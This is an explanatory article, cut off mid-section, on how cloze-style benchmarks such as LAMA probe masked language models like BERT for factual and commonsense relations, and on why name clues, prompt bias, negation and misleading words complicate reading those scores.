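# Relational knowledge in masked language models, and why commonsense cloze tests find so little of it

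## What are masked language models, relation triples and cloze tests?

A masked language model is a neural network that learns by restoring hidden words in ordinary text. The standard example is BERT, which researchers at Google released in 2018. The model uses the words on both sides of a gap to assign a probability to every word that might fill it. If it completes "Dante was born in [MASK]" with "Florence", it has, in some sense, retained a fact about his life from its training text. In 2019 researchers began to use such sentences to measure how much these models retain. The results were encouraging for facts about people and places but poor for everyday facts, such as that butter comes from milk. The reason is still disputed. Possible causes include the test's short stock sentences, what people choose to write down, and the way masked models store relations between things.

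### Masked training

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes the training procedure. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and then picks 15% of the tokens at random. It replaces 80% of these with the symbol [MASK] and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. In the paper's example, the sentence is "my dog is hairy" and the program picks "hairy". The network usually receives "my dog is [MASK]", but sometimes it receives "my dog is apple" or the original sentence. The correct output is "hairy" in all three cases.

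The other 20% of the selected words are not replaced with [MASK] because [MASK] never appears in the tasks people later use the model for. Any visible word might be a random replacement, so the network has to maintain a useful representation of each one.

BERT is a Transformer, a network in which every position in the text can draw on every other position in each layer. BERT-base has 12 layers and 110 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and BERT-large has 24 layers and 340 million. At each picked position, the last layer produces a vector, and an output step turns that vector into 30,000 probabilities, one per vocabulary entry. Training adjusts the parameters to make the original word more probable. The training text was 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion from English Wikipedia, and the network went through all of it about 40 times.

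The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. *Entropy-aware Masking for Masked Language Modeling* (2026) gives its usual form. With *x* for the original text, *x̃* for the version with words hidden, and *M* for the set of picked positions, it is

$$L_{\text{masked}} = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid \tilde{x})$$

If the network gives "hairy" a probability of 0.5, that position adds about 0.7 to the loss, compared with 4.6 at a probability of 0.01.

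The network lowers this sum by matching how often each word fills a given kind of gap in real text. The sum doesn't measure whether the completed sentence is true. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (2023) states formally that, in the limit, the output at a hidden position approaches the true distribution of words there, given the visible ones. So even a perfect masked model, given "Birds have [MASK]", would output what people tend to write there, which need not be the most important truth about birds.

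A left-to-right model, such as those in the GPT series, minimises a different sum:

$$L_{\text{next}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A left-to-right model predicts every token, but only from the tokens before it. A masked model uses context on both sides but learns from only 15% of the tokens. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019) point out in *XLNet* that the masked loss also treats the hidden words as independent of one another, given the visible words. If both halves of "Hong Kong" are hidden, BERT has to predict each half separately, whereas a left-to-right model predicts "Hong" and then "Kong" given "Hong". This is one reason the tests below use only one-word answers. Yang and colleagues also object that [MASK] appears in training but not in the tasks the model is later used for. This objection mostly doesn't apply to cloze tests, which give the model the kind of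 input it was trained on.

The 15% masking rate is a convention. Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, found that 40% worked better for models the size of BERT-large, as measured after further training on standard language tasks. Hiding more words gives the network more predictions to learn from but less context for each. *Beyond IceBERT* (2026) reports training a family of Icelandic masked models at a rate of 30%, lowered to 15% near the end. Masked diffusion models use the method to generate text. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) explains that they train much as BERT does, but with a randomly varying share of hidden tokens, and that they write by starting from a row of masks and filling in a few at a time.

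### From a triple to a sentence

To test what a model has retained, researchers take facts from knowledge bases, which store them in a regular form. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (Safavi and Koutra, 2021) defines a knowledge base as a set of entities *E*, a set of relation types *R*, and a set of triples (*s*, *r*, *o*), where the subject *s* and object *o* are in *E* and the relation *r* is in *R*. For example, (Dante, born in, Florence) and (butter, made of, milk) are triples.

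Those two examples come from different kinds of knowledge base. Wikidata, the sister project of Wikipedia, is an encyclopedic knowledge base that volunteers maintain. Its entities have types and fixed identities, so Paris in France and Paris in Texas are separate entries. ConceptNet collects commonsense knowledge, and its subjects and objects are free-text phrases, so "spring" may mean a season or a metal coil. It grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, a project that gathered sentences about everyday life from the public, and it also draws on experts and on games whose players supply data. Some of its relations concern things (HasA, MadeOf, UsedFor, Causes), but others, such as Synonym and DerivedFrom, concern words, so "common sense" describes them only loosely.

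A masked model takes text as input, so the tester has to turn each triple into a sentence, usually with a template, which is a fixed pattern for one relation. For (butter, made of, milk), the template might be "[X] is made of [Y]". The tester puts "butter" in the first slot and [MASK] in the second, runs the model once without further training, and checks how highly "milk" ranks among the words predicted for the gap. The name "cloze test" comes from Wilson Taylor, who proposed gap-filling in 1953 as a way to measure how readable a text is.

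Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, built the first large benchmark of this kind, LAMA, which draws on Wikidata and ConceptNet among other sources. They wrote one template by hand for each Wikidata relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]". For each ConceptNet triple, they searched the Open Mind sentences for one that contained both the subject and the object, then hid the object. If several sentences fitted, they chose one at random.

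In *Why Do Masked Neural Language Models Still Need Common Sense Knowledge?*, Kwon, Kang and colleagues (2019) instead took recurring patterns from the Open Mind sentences and applied them across a whole relation. One pattern yields "children and [MASK] are opposite", where the answer is "adults". Such patterns easily produce bad grammar ("opera is a…"). In *Why Do Neural Language Models Still Need Commonsense Knowledge*, Kwon, Kang and colleagues (2022) therefore revised the test by writing several templates for each relation, generating variants with articles and plurals, and keeping the sentence to which an early GPT model assigned the highest probability.

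Both groups accept only single-token answers, such as "milk" but not "sour cream". Petroni and colleagues argue that longer answers would require extra settings, such as how many candidate phrases to keep and how to correct for their length, and that these would obscure the knowledge under test. They also hide only the object of each triple, because reversing the relation ("contained by" for "contains") can turn a question about the subject into one about the object, and a relation can be worded in too many ways for any one wording to count as correct. A longer list of candidates makes the right one harder to rank first, so they have every model choose from the roughly 21,000 tokens that all the models in their comparison share.

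### Scoring the answers

LAMA measures precision at *k*, or P@k. A triple scores 1 if the listed object is among the model's *k* most probable words and 0 otherwise. Petroni and colleagues average these scores over the triples of each relation and then over relations. When a subject has several correct objects, they test each one separately and remove the other known correct objects from the candidates before ranking, so that a model doesn't lose a point for ranking another correct answer higher.

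The 2022 study by Kwon and colleagues uses hits@k, which works on the whole set of answers at once. If *O* is the set of objects that ConceptNet lists for a subject and a relation, then

$$\text{hits@}k = \frac{|\,\text{top } k \text{ words} \cap O\,|}{|O|}$$

P@1 and hits@1 can give very different scores for the same predictions. Suppose that a knowledge base lists four objects for a subject, and a model ranks exactly those four words at the top. P@1 tests each object separately, after removing the other three from the ranking, so all four pass and the score is 100%. Hits@1 counts only the top word, which is one of the four answers, so the score is 25%, the highest possible for this subject. This limit matters less for MadeOf, where ConceptNet lists 1.16 answers per subject on average, than for UsedFor (3.01) or Causes (3.68), and it mostly disappears once *k* reaches 10.

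The averaging also differs. Kwon and colleagues report a macro average, which counts every relation equally, and a micro average, which weights each relation by its number of samples. Their test has 252,003 samples for the vague relation RelatedTo, almost half of the total, and 303 for MadeOf, so the micro average largely reflects performance on RelatedTo. Because the relations, sentences and candidate words differ as well, a P@k from LAMA cannot be compared directly with a hits@k from Kwon and colleagues, even for the same BERT model.

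### A worked example

Among the sample outputs that Petroni and colleagues published is one for the ConceptNet triple (birds, HasA, feathers). The sentence is "Birds have [MASK]", and these are BERT-large's five most probable words, with the log probabilities converted into percentages:

| Rank | Word | Log probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wings | −1.8 | 17% |
| 2 | nests | −3.1 | 4.5% |
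| 3 | feathers | −3.2 | 4.1% |
| 4 | died | −3.7 | 2.5% |
| 5 | eggs | −3.9 | 2.0% |

The listed answer, "feathers", is third, so the item fails at P@1 and passes at P@10. This failure is strange because birds do have wings. If ConceptNet also listed "wings", the scoring rule would remove it and "feathers" would move up to second, still failing at P@1 because "nests" would be ahead of it. "Died" isn't something birds possess, but "Birds have died" is good English, which the training loss rewards. The sentence was meant to express the relation HasA, but its two visible words also allow "have" to be read as an auxiliary verb.

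### Three senses of "knowing" a relation

Petroni and colleagues adopt a deliberately thin definition of knowledge, based on a model's output, on which a model knows a fact if it predicts the hidden object in a sentence that expresses it. By this definition, BERT-large does not know that birds have feathers at *k* = 1, where only the top prediction counts, because its top prediction for "Birds have [MASK]" is not "feathers".

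Someone may still be able to make the model output "feathers" by rewording the sentence, adding examples in front of it, or training the model a little further. Petroni and colleagues call their scores a lower bound for this reason. They found that other templates did better for some relations and worse for others, and they compare this to a database that stores a relation as "works-for" and returns nothing to a user who types "is-working-for". Safavi and Koutra report that automatic searches for better prompts raised scores on LAMA's facts. They add that such a search can fit the prompt to the pattern of answers in the test, so some of the success may come from the prompt.

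A much stronger claim is that the model holds the relation in a form it can use elsewhere. For birds and feathers, this would mean giving the same answer when the prompt is paraphrased, distinguishing what birds have from what they lack, and using the fact in a task that never states it. One correct cloze answer is weak evidence for any of these abilities. Petroni and colleagues warn that BERT may get a fact right merely because its subject and object often occur together in the training text. Safavi and Koutra report that BERT-family models typically give inconsistent answers when a prompt is paraphrased.

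A model that gives a wrong answer to one sentence might still give the right word for another. Much of the debate over whether language models "know" things conflates these claims. Safavi and Koutra observe that researchers have each set their own standard for what a model should know, and so have reached different conclusions.

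## How well did masked models recall facts in the first large test?

LAMA consists of about 51,000 cloze sentences. When Petroni and colleagues published it in September 2019, BERT-large scored highest of six models on every source. On the largest source, BERT-large's first choice was right for about a third of the facts. A conventional system that extracted the same facts from sentences stating them did only slightly better.

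### Four sources of test items

Google-RE is a set of facts about public figures that Google took from Wikipedia. Google had human judges check the facts, according to Google Research's *Free Language Lessons for Computers*. LAMA uses the places of birth, dates of birth and places of death, but leaves out two relations about education because most of their answers are several tokens long.

T-REx is a dataset in which a program paired Wikidata triples with Wikipedia sentences that express them. LAMA takes up to 1,000 facts from T-REx for each of 41 relations. Petroni and colleagues cite an accuracy of 97.8% for the program on a test set, but Kalo and Fichtel (2022), in *KAMEL*, rate the quality of T-REx as rather low because of the tool that identified the entities.

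SQuAD is a set of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages. Petroni and colleagues chose 305 questions that make sense without the passage and rewrote each one by hand as a statement with a gap, so "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed by ___." The commonsense items come from ConceptNet, and BERT-large scored 19.2% on them.

The sample items below come from *BERTnesia* (2020), a later study that reused the benchmark.

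| Source | Relations | Items | Sample sentence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 3 | 5,527 | Eyolf Kleven was born in [MASK]. | Copenhagen |
| T-REx | 41 | 34,039 | The capital of Germany is [MASK]. | Berlin |
| ConceptNet | 16 | 11,458 | Rocks are [MASK]. | solid |
| SQuAD | – | 305 | Nathan Alterman was a [MASK]. | poet |

LAMA requires every answer to be a single token, which limits the facts it can test. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *BEAR*, checked the names of 194 UN member countries and found that case-sensitive BERT splits 32% of them into pieces. "Togo", for instance, becomes "To" and "go", so it cannot be an answer. The remaining answers are common words, and those that name places are usually countries and large cities. Kalo and Fichtel consider these easier to predict. Their benchmark allows longer answers and covers 234 relations. Large left-to-right models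 that reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 52.9% on LAMA reached only 17.6% on it. LAMA's figures therefore measure recall of fairly prominent one-word answers, and would probably be lower for a broader sample of facts.

### The systems BERT had to beat

A P@1 of 30% means little without something to compare it with. Petroni and colleagues used three baselines.

For each relation, the frequency baseline ignores the subject and ranks words by how often they occur as answers in the test data. More than half of the answers for native language are "French" (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019, *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*), so the baseline puts "French" first for everybody. Because it uses the test's own answers, it scores as high as any model could by giving every subject the same answer.

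The relation extractor is a 2017 neural network trained on Wikipedia sentences labelled with Wikidata relations. It extracts triples from the sentences that express the test facts, and these triples form a small knowledge base. To answer a test item, the system finds the subject in this knowledge base and ranks its objects by the extractor's confidence.

Finding the subject is hard because a sentence may call Dante "Alighieri" or "the poet". The naive version of the system accepts only exact matches between names. The oracle version uses the correct answer. If the extractor finds any triple with the right relation in the sentence about Dante's birth, the oracle treats the triple's subject as Dante and its object as Florence. The system can score a point even when the extractor picked out the wrong person and town.

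DrQA is a question-answering system that searches Wikipedia for articles that share distinctive words with the question, then uses a neural network to select an answer from the text. Its developers trained that network on SQuAD questions, which gives DrQA an advantage on LAMA's SQuAD items.

The other language models scored lower than BERT on T-REx. The best of them, a left-to-right model called Transformer-XL, reached 18.3%. But it was trained on 103 million words and BERT on 3.3 billion, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of masked training. Petroni and colleagues state that they compared finished models rather than training methods.

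### Scores on factual items

These are the 2019 scores, as mean P@1 in percent:

| Source | Frequency | Extractor, naive | Extractor, oracle | DrQA | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 4.4 | 1.2 | 7.6 | – | 9.8 | 10.5 |
| T-REx | 22.0 | 6.1 | 33.8 | – | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| SQuAD | – | – | – | 37.5 | 14.1 | 17.4 |

On Google-RE, BERT-large beat even the oracle extractor on average, but its scores varied widely across the three relations. It scored 16.1% on places of birth and 14.0% on places of death, compared with 13.8% and 7.2% for the extractor. On dates of birth it scored only 1.4%, while guessing the most common year for everyone would score 1.9%.

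On T-REx, BERT-large scored 1.5 points below the oracle extractor and 26 points above the naive one, so the claim that BERT was "competitive" with relation extraction depends on how one regards the oracle. Petroni and colleagues treat the oracle as a generous advantage for the extractor, which it is. They also gave the extractor more text, which did not significantly change its score. However, they tested only one extractor, which was already two years old, and *AutoPrompt* (2020) notes that its training did not cover two of the 41 relations.

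The two systems also do different tasks. The extractor is given the relevant sentence, while BERT has only the template and what it retained from training. *AutoPrompt* reports an experiment that separates extracting a fact from recalling it. With the supporting sentence placed before LAMA's template, BERT scored 69.1% and the extractor 58.0%, under scoring rules that were more lenient to the extractor. The experimenters then replaced the answer in each sentence with a random alternative, for example changing the actor Ryo Kase's birthplace from Yokohama to Yorkshire. The extractor's score barely changed, at 58.8%, but BERT's fell to 28.0%.

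Some of that fall may have occurred because the altered sentences are implausible. The one about Kase, for example, still describes a Japanese actor. But a drop of 41 points is hard to explain unless many of BERT's original answers came from its parameters rather than the sentence. This is better evidence of stored information than the 2019 comparison, which gave BERT no sentence it could have used instead.

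DrQA was well ahead on SQuAD at P@1. The gap narrowed at P@10, where BERT-large scored 57.1% and DrQA 63.5%. Petroni and colleagues call this gap remarkably small, given that BERT had no training in question answering and no access to documents. But allowing ten answers favours a system that produces plausible words of the right kind. A model that answers a question about a profession with ten common professions will often include the right one.

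The 2019 paper ran DrQA only on SQuAD. *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (Petroni, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) added results for Google-RE and T-REx. DrQA scored 43.3% on Google-RE, about four times BERT-large's score, but only 25.8% on T-REx, where BERT-large was ahead. Dates of birth account for much of the difference on Google-RE, with 42.9% for DrQA and 1.4% for BERT-large. When the matching Wikipedia snippet was added after the question, BERT-large filled in 98.1% of these dates correctly, so the cloze format was not what held it back. It had not retained the years in a form that the template alone could retrieve.

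### One-to-one relations and the rest

The T-REx average also combines three types of relation. In a one-to-one relation, each subject has one object that no other subject shares, as with countries and their capitals. In an N-to-1 relation, many subjects can share an object, as many people share a native language. In an N-to-M relation, a subject can also have several objects, as a country can have several neighbours.

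| Type | Relations | Frequency | Extractor, oracle | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 2 | 1.8 | 10.0 | 74.5 |
| N-to-1 | 23 | 23.9 | 33.8 | 34.2 |
| N-to-M | 16 | 22.0 | 36.7 | 24.3 |

The 74.5%, the most striking number in the paper, comes from only two one-to-one relations, "[X] is the capital of [Y]" and "The capital of [X] is [Y]", which are the same relation in opposite directions. They contribute 937 of the 34,039 facts but count as two of the 41 relations in the average. Over the other 39 relations, BERT-large averages 30.1% and the oracle extractor 35.0%, so the capital relations account for much of the near-tie on T-REx.

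On N-to-M relations, by contrast, BERT-large scored only 2.4 points above the frequency baseline and slightly below BERT-base, which scored 24.7%. A model that ignored the subject entirely could get most of BERT-large's score.

Part of this weakness may come from the test. Wiland and colleagues object that LAMA accepts one answer and counts other true ones as errors. For "Germany shares a border with [MASK]", the expected answer is "Poland", and "Denmark" is counted as wrong. Petroni and colleagues describe a filter for other known answers, which should prevent this. But Kalo and Fichtel found that only 1,035 of LAMA's 31,479 combinations of subject and relation have more than one listed answer. A filter that relies on such a list can seldom remove anything, and true answers missing from the list still count as errors. Jiang and colleagues mention no filter in their scoring, yet they obtained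 the same 31.1% and 32.3% for the two BERT models, so the filter seems to have had almost no effect at P@1.

Some of the published sample outputs also count as errors only because of a plural or a spelling variant. Asked what class the English bulldog belongs to, BERT-large put "dogs" first, and the listed answer was "dog". For the party of the Australian politician Gordon Scholes, it put "Labour" ahead of the listed "Labor". Other answers were wrong by a small margin, as when it gave Rome almost the same probability as the correct answer, Florence, for the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti. The wrong answers were generally of the right type, such as another city or another language. Across T-REx, the right word was among BERT's top ten about 60% of the time and its top hundred about 80% of the time.

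### What goes with a right answer

Petroni and colleagues looked for properties of the T-REx items that correlated with success at P@1. They used the Pearson coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship.

| Property | Correlation with P@1 |
|---|---|
| Log probability of BERT-large's first choice | 0.42 |
| Similarity of subject and object word vectors | 0.31 |
| Mentions of the object in the training text | 0.20 |
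| Number of words in the subject | 0.12 |
| Mentions of the subject in the training text | −0.05 |

The correlation with log probability means BERT-large was more often right when it was more confident. This would be useful to anyone extracting facts from the model, since they could discard low-confidence answers. The paper calls the relationship strong, though a correlation of 0.42 accounts for only about 18% of the variance.

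BERT did no better on people whom its training text mentions often, although one would expect it to if it learned facts about a person from repeated mentions. It did better when the answer was a common word, as would a model that falls back on common words when it has little evidence. The correlation of 0.20 is too weak to establish that BERT does this, and the researchers had to count mentions in a reconstruction of the training text because the original was not available.

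### Is the score a lower bound?

*AutoPrompt* lists BERT-base's scores for individual templates, and these lend some support to the argument that LAMA's scores are a lower bound because other wordings might do better. The template "[X] is [Y] citizen" scores 0.0%. It needs an adjective such as "Italian", but the relation's objects are countries such as "Italy", so the score doesn't show whether BERT associates people with their countries.

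Four other relations share the template "[X] is located in [Y]", although the correct answer is a country for one and a continent for another, and nothing in the sentence indicates which is wanted. BERT-base scores 25.4% on the continent relation. Wiland and colleagues found that the sample for this relation is full of small Antarctic islands, so a model that always answered "Antarctica" would score 72%. Jiang and colleagues call the hand-written templates a "somewhat weak lower bound", and better prompts raise the scores.

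But the argument only covers errors that come from wording. A model can also get an item right without having retained anything about its subject, which inflates the score. The frequency baseline's 22.0% on T-REx shows how large this effect could be. So 32.3% is a lower bound on the share of gaps that BERT-large would fill correctly under the best wording, not on the share of facts it has stored. That fits the paper's output-based definition of knowledge but not a more demanding one.

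Jiang and colleagues tested how much the uneven distribution of answers inflates the models' scores. They calculated accuracy separately for each distinct answer and then averaged the results, so that "French" counts once however many questions have it as the answer. The score for always choosing the most common answer fell from 22.0% to 2.2%, while BERT-large's score fell from 32.3% to 25.7%. BERT-large's right answers therefore cannot have come only from repeating the most common answer for each relation.

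### Recall or association?

A model could still vary its answers with the subject without understanding the relation, by relying on which words occur together. Petroni and colleagues warned of this co-occurrence problem when discussing Google-RE, whose source sentences were probably in BERT's training text.

Another test used real sentences in place of templates. It covered up to 100 facts per relation, with ten Wikipedia sentences for each fact and the object hidden in each sentence. On average, BERT ranked the right word near the top, and its rankings varied less from sentence to sentence than those of most other models. BERT may have seen those sentences in training. But the original version of ELMo, an earlier model that reads text in both directions, came fairly close to BERT although its training text did not include Wikipedia. So a model can do well on this test without having memorized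 the sentences.

Dufter, Kassner and Schütze (2021), in *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?*, later supplied a baseline that the 2019 comparison lacked. They used fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector based on the company it keeps. For each relation they collected all the objects in the test into a candidate list *C*. Given a subject with vector $e_s$, their method picks the candidate whose vector points in the most similar direction:

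$$\hat{o} = \arg\max_{c \in C} \cos(e_s, e_c)$$

The relation affects this formula only through the candidate list. If place of birth and place of death have the same list, the method must give a person the same city for both. Even so, fastText scored 41.2% on LAMA's T-REx facts, while BERT-base, choosing from the same candidates, scored 39.6%. When the researchers removed items whose answer was the most common one for the relation, fastText rose to 42.5% and BERT-base fell to 35.7%.

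The candidate list helps fastText a lot because it supplies the right type of answer, which BERT has to infer from the template. FastText also needed a vocabulary of a million entries to reach this score. With BERT's own vocabulary of 30,000, it scored 26.9%, well below BERT. Dufter and colleagues acknowledge both points. Their result shows that, once the type of answer is fixed, a method with no representation of the relation can match BERT's score on these facts, but it does not show that BERT works by association alone.

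## Does a right answer show that the model knows the fact?

A model can fill a gap correctly without having stored the fact. The subject's name may hint at the answer, or the template may make one city or country the likely answer for any subject. From 2019 on, several groups altered LAMA's sentences or its selection of facts to find out how much of BERT's score such clues could explain.

### Guessing from the name

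BERT-base correctly predicts French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais. But Jean is a typical French name, so the model may be relying on the name rather than on knowledge of the actor. For Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, it predicts Italian. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) gives both examples. It also reports that BERT-base predicts Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane, all French-speaking actors.

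LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names", was made to measure the effect of revealing names. It consists of the Google-RE and T-REx parts of LAMA without the facts that contain such names. The first filter deletes an item if the answer is part of the subject's name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by [MASK]". This removes 12% of all items and 81% of those about manufacturers. The second filter uses BERT to check people's names. For each part of a person's name, BERT completes the sentence "[X] is a common name in the following language: [MASK]", with "city" or "country" in place of "language" for some relations. The filter deletes the item if the right answer is among BERT's top three words for either part.

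BERT-base's mean P@1 fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first filter and to 20.2% after both. For BERT-large, the figures were 30.6%, 24.6% and 23.0%. The effect differed greatly between relations, as these scores for BERT-base show:

| Relation | All items (%) | After both filters (%) | Items left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 85.6 | 31.4 | 191 of 982 |
| Named after | 61.6 | 5.0 | 160 of 645 |
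| Native language | 72.2 | 45.8 | 415 of 977 |
| Place of birth (T-REx) | 21.1 | 9.8 | 728 of 944 |
| Capital of | 73.9 | 74.8 | 218 of 234 |
| Member of | 67.1 | 67.1 | 225 of 225 |

BERT's lower score after filtering is unlikely to be due to the remaining facts being more obscure, because a second model's score barely fell. Poerner and colleagues made this model by replacing each subject's name with a single vector computed from Wikipedia's text and links, so that BERT could no longer read the name. It scored 29.1% before filtering and 28.2% after. On facts about people's native languages, it lost 4 points, while ordinary BERT-base lost 26.

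However, not every deleted item was a guess. BERT may well have stored the fact that Fiat makes the Multipla, but its answer to the question can't show that. The filter also keeps people whose names suggest the wrong language, and relying on names lowers BERT's accuracy on these people. LAMA-UHN therefore measures recall where the name doesn't help, not the share of BERT's original answers that were guesses.

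Some clues also get past the filters. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, trained a naive Bayes classifier on Wikidata facts that do not appear in LAMA. The classifier only counts how often each word in a subject's name goes with each answer, yet it got 24.6% of LAMA's T-REx facts right. For "member of" it reached 59.6%, because an organisation with "football" in its name usually belongs to FIFA. BERT-base scored only a little higher on that relation, at 67.1%, and the filters did not change its score. However, the classifier learned from labelled examples of each relation, while BERT had only a template.

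### What the template contributes

In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) studied prompt bias, the tendency of a template to produce the same answers whatever subject is put into it. LAMA's answers are very unevenly distributed, so a template that happens to favour the common ones will score well. The researchers built a second dataset, WIKI-UNI, with the same 41 relations but with every answer equally frequent within its relation. BEAR, a later benchmark by Wiland and colleagues, also balances its answers.

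In LAMA, the five most common answers to a relation cover 48.0% of its items on average, compared with 7.8% in WIKI-UNI. Yet BERT-large's five most frequent predictions covered similar shares of the items in both, 57.9% in LAMA and 52.2% in WIKI-UNI. Its P@1 fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI.

Cao and colleagues then hid the subject as well, as in "[MASK] was born in [MASK]", and recorded the probabilities at the second mask. In more than half the relations, these probabilities correlated above 0.6 with the distribution of BERT's answers to the full WIKI-UNI questions. Cao and colleagues describe this as guided guessing, in which the template sets the likely answers and the subject shifts them moderately.

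They also conclude that an improved prompt can score higher without retrieving facts better. For the relation between people and the cities where they worked, "[X] used to work in [Y]" scores 11.0% on LAMA, while "[X] was born in [Y]" scores 40.3%. The second template expresses the wrong relation, but the answers it tends to produce are closer to those in the test. This is good evidence for their conclusion, but it doesn't show that every improvement is spurious, since some of the original templates are faulty. For citizenship, the ungrammatical "[X] is [Y] citizen" scores 0%, and "[X] returned to [Y]" scores 43.6%.

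The fall to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI probably has more than one cause. When Jiang and colleagues gave each distinct answer equal weight on LAMA's own facts, BERT-large still scored 25.7%, so WIKI-UNI's facts may also be less familiar to it. Always naming the most common answer would score only 1.7% on WIKI-UNI, so BERT must have used the subject for most of its right answers there, although it may have used the subject's name as a clue.

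### What examples and added text contribute

Scores rise when a few solved examples precede the question, such as "Obama was born in Hawaii" before a question about Steve Jobs's birthplace. With ten examples per question, none containing the right answer, Cao and colleagues raised BERT-large's P@1 on LAMA from 30.4% to 36.2%. Adding the examples changed 11.8% of the answers from wrong to right and 5.9% from right to wrong.

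To find out why, the researchers assigned each relation an answer type, such as city or sovereign state, using the most specific Wikidata type that covered more than 80% of the relation's answers. They then ranked each right answer only against other words of its type. The examples raised the right answer's rank within its type in 33% of cases, lowered it in 31% and left it unchanged in the rest. So the examples showed BERT what type of answer to give, which the researchers call type guidance, but did not help it choose between two cities or two countries.

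This finding also counts in BERT's favour. For country of citizenship, the examples raised precision by 43 points, almost entirely by making BERT answer with a country. BERT must already have ranked the right country above the others for those people, but the template's bad grammar had hidden this. The gain doesn't show whether that ranking came from facts about the people or from their names.

Another way to help the model is to add a relevant passage. Cao and colleagues added the first paragraph of the article that DrQA's search component retrieved, and P@1 rose to 41.4%. The gain came from answer leakage, meaning that the passage revealed the answer. P@1 rose from 34.8% to 64.1% where the paragraph contained the answer, but fell slightly, from 25.4% to 23.3%, where it did not.

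A passage can also leak the answer indirectly. When the researchers masked the answer inside the passage, the overall score was still 35.7%. They divided the affected items by whether BERT could restore the masked word from the rest of the passage. The passage raised the score by 21 points where BERT could restore the word and by 7 where it couldn't. A high score with added text is therefore mostly evidence that BERT can get the answer from the text, and only weak evidence that it had stored the fact.

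### Negation and misleading words

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, inserted "not" or a similar word into LAMA's sentences. A correct answer to the original should be wrong for the negated version, so the model's first choice ought to change. BERT-large's first choice for "Birds can [MASK]" was "fly", with a probability of about 61%, and it was still "fly" for "Birds cannot [MASK]", at about 74%. Its first choice stayed the same for 45% of T-REx's N-to-1 facts, 54% of the N-to-M facts and 31% of the commonsense items they tested. In other cases it changed, as with "Lexus is not owned by [MASK]", where it switched from Toyota to Ferrari.

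An obvious reply is that this tests whether BERT understands "not", and a model could store the fact that birds fly without understanding negation. Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, provide strong support for it. They gave BERT-base pairs of sentences such as "Humans have a rational soul" and "Humans do not have a rational [MASK]", and trained it to make "soul" unlikely in the second. If $x_u$ is the unwanted word and $x_{1:T}$ the pair of sentences, the loss is

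$$L_{UL} = -\log\big(1 - p(x_u \mid x_{1:T})\big)$$

which grows as the model gives the unwanted word more probability. In an equal number of pairs the second sentence was not negated, and there the training held BERT to its original predictions.

The share of negated T-REx questions for which BERT still put the original answer first fell from 21.4% to 11.9%. Its scores on ordinary questions barely changed, going from 29.1% to 29.3% on T-REx and from 15.7% to 15.5% on ConceptNet. BERT's handling of "not" changed while its recall stayed the same, so failure on negated questions is poor evidence that the facts are missing.

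Gains from further training don't show that the trained model understands negation. For "Charles Nodier did not die in [MASK]", its top words were "vain", "error" and "doubt". *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) reports similar gains from another form of further training, but warns that a model can get a low error rate on these questions by answering at random.

The other test by Kassner and Schütze is harder to dismiss, because it leaves the statement itself alone. They put a misleading word in front of it, as in "Talk? Birds can [MASK]", and BERT-large then gave "talk" a probability of about 82% and "fly" about 8%. They used only questions that BERT-large had answered correctly, so each score started at 100%. The table gives the number of points lost:

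| Source | Items | Random word | Wrong answer BERT had ranked high | Same, 20 sentences earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE, place of birth | 386 | 11.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 |
| T-REx, one-to-one | 661 | 12.7 | 30.1 | 28.1 |
| T-REx, N-to-1 | 7,034 | 22.1 | 59.9 | 41.2 |
| T-REx, N-to-M | 2,774 | 26.6 | 58.7 | 43.9 |
| ConceptNet | 146 | 52.1 | 82.9 | 70.6 |

Kassner and Schütze suggest that BERT may be matching the question to similar text instead of recalling knowledge. But a model trained to restore hidden words would also learn to reuse words from the passage, because they often appear again. The test shows how easily a word in the context outweighs whatever BERT has stored. Birthplace answers were easy to change. BERT-large gave Moscow, Anatoly Alexine's correct birthplace, a probability of about 30% and Kiev about 20%, but putting "Kiev?" in front of the question raised Kiev to nearly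 100%. Even random words removed half of the right answers on the commonsense items, although there were only 146 of these items.

### The same fact in other words

Rewording a question without changing its meaning avoids both problems. For *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) wrote and collected ParaRel, a set of 328 patterns, about nine for each of 38 LAMA relations. They measured consistency on the 31 relations in which each subject has a single right answer. To make the task easier, they let the model choose only among the answers that occur in the data for the relation being tested.

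For a relation with *n* patterns and a set of facts *D*, let $\hat{o}_k(d)$ be the model's answer for fact *d* under pattern *k*. Consistency is the share of pattern pairs that yield the same answer, right or wrong:

$$\text{Consistency} = \frac{2}{|D|\,n(n-1)} \sum_{d \in D} \sum_{k<l} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{o}_k(d) = \hat{o}_l(d)\big]$$

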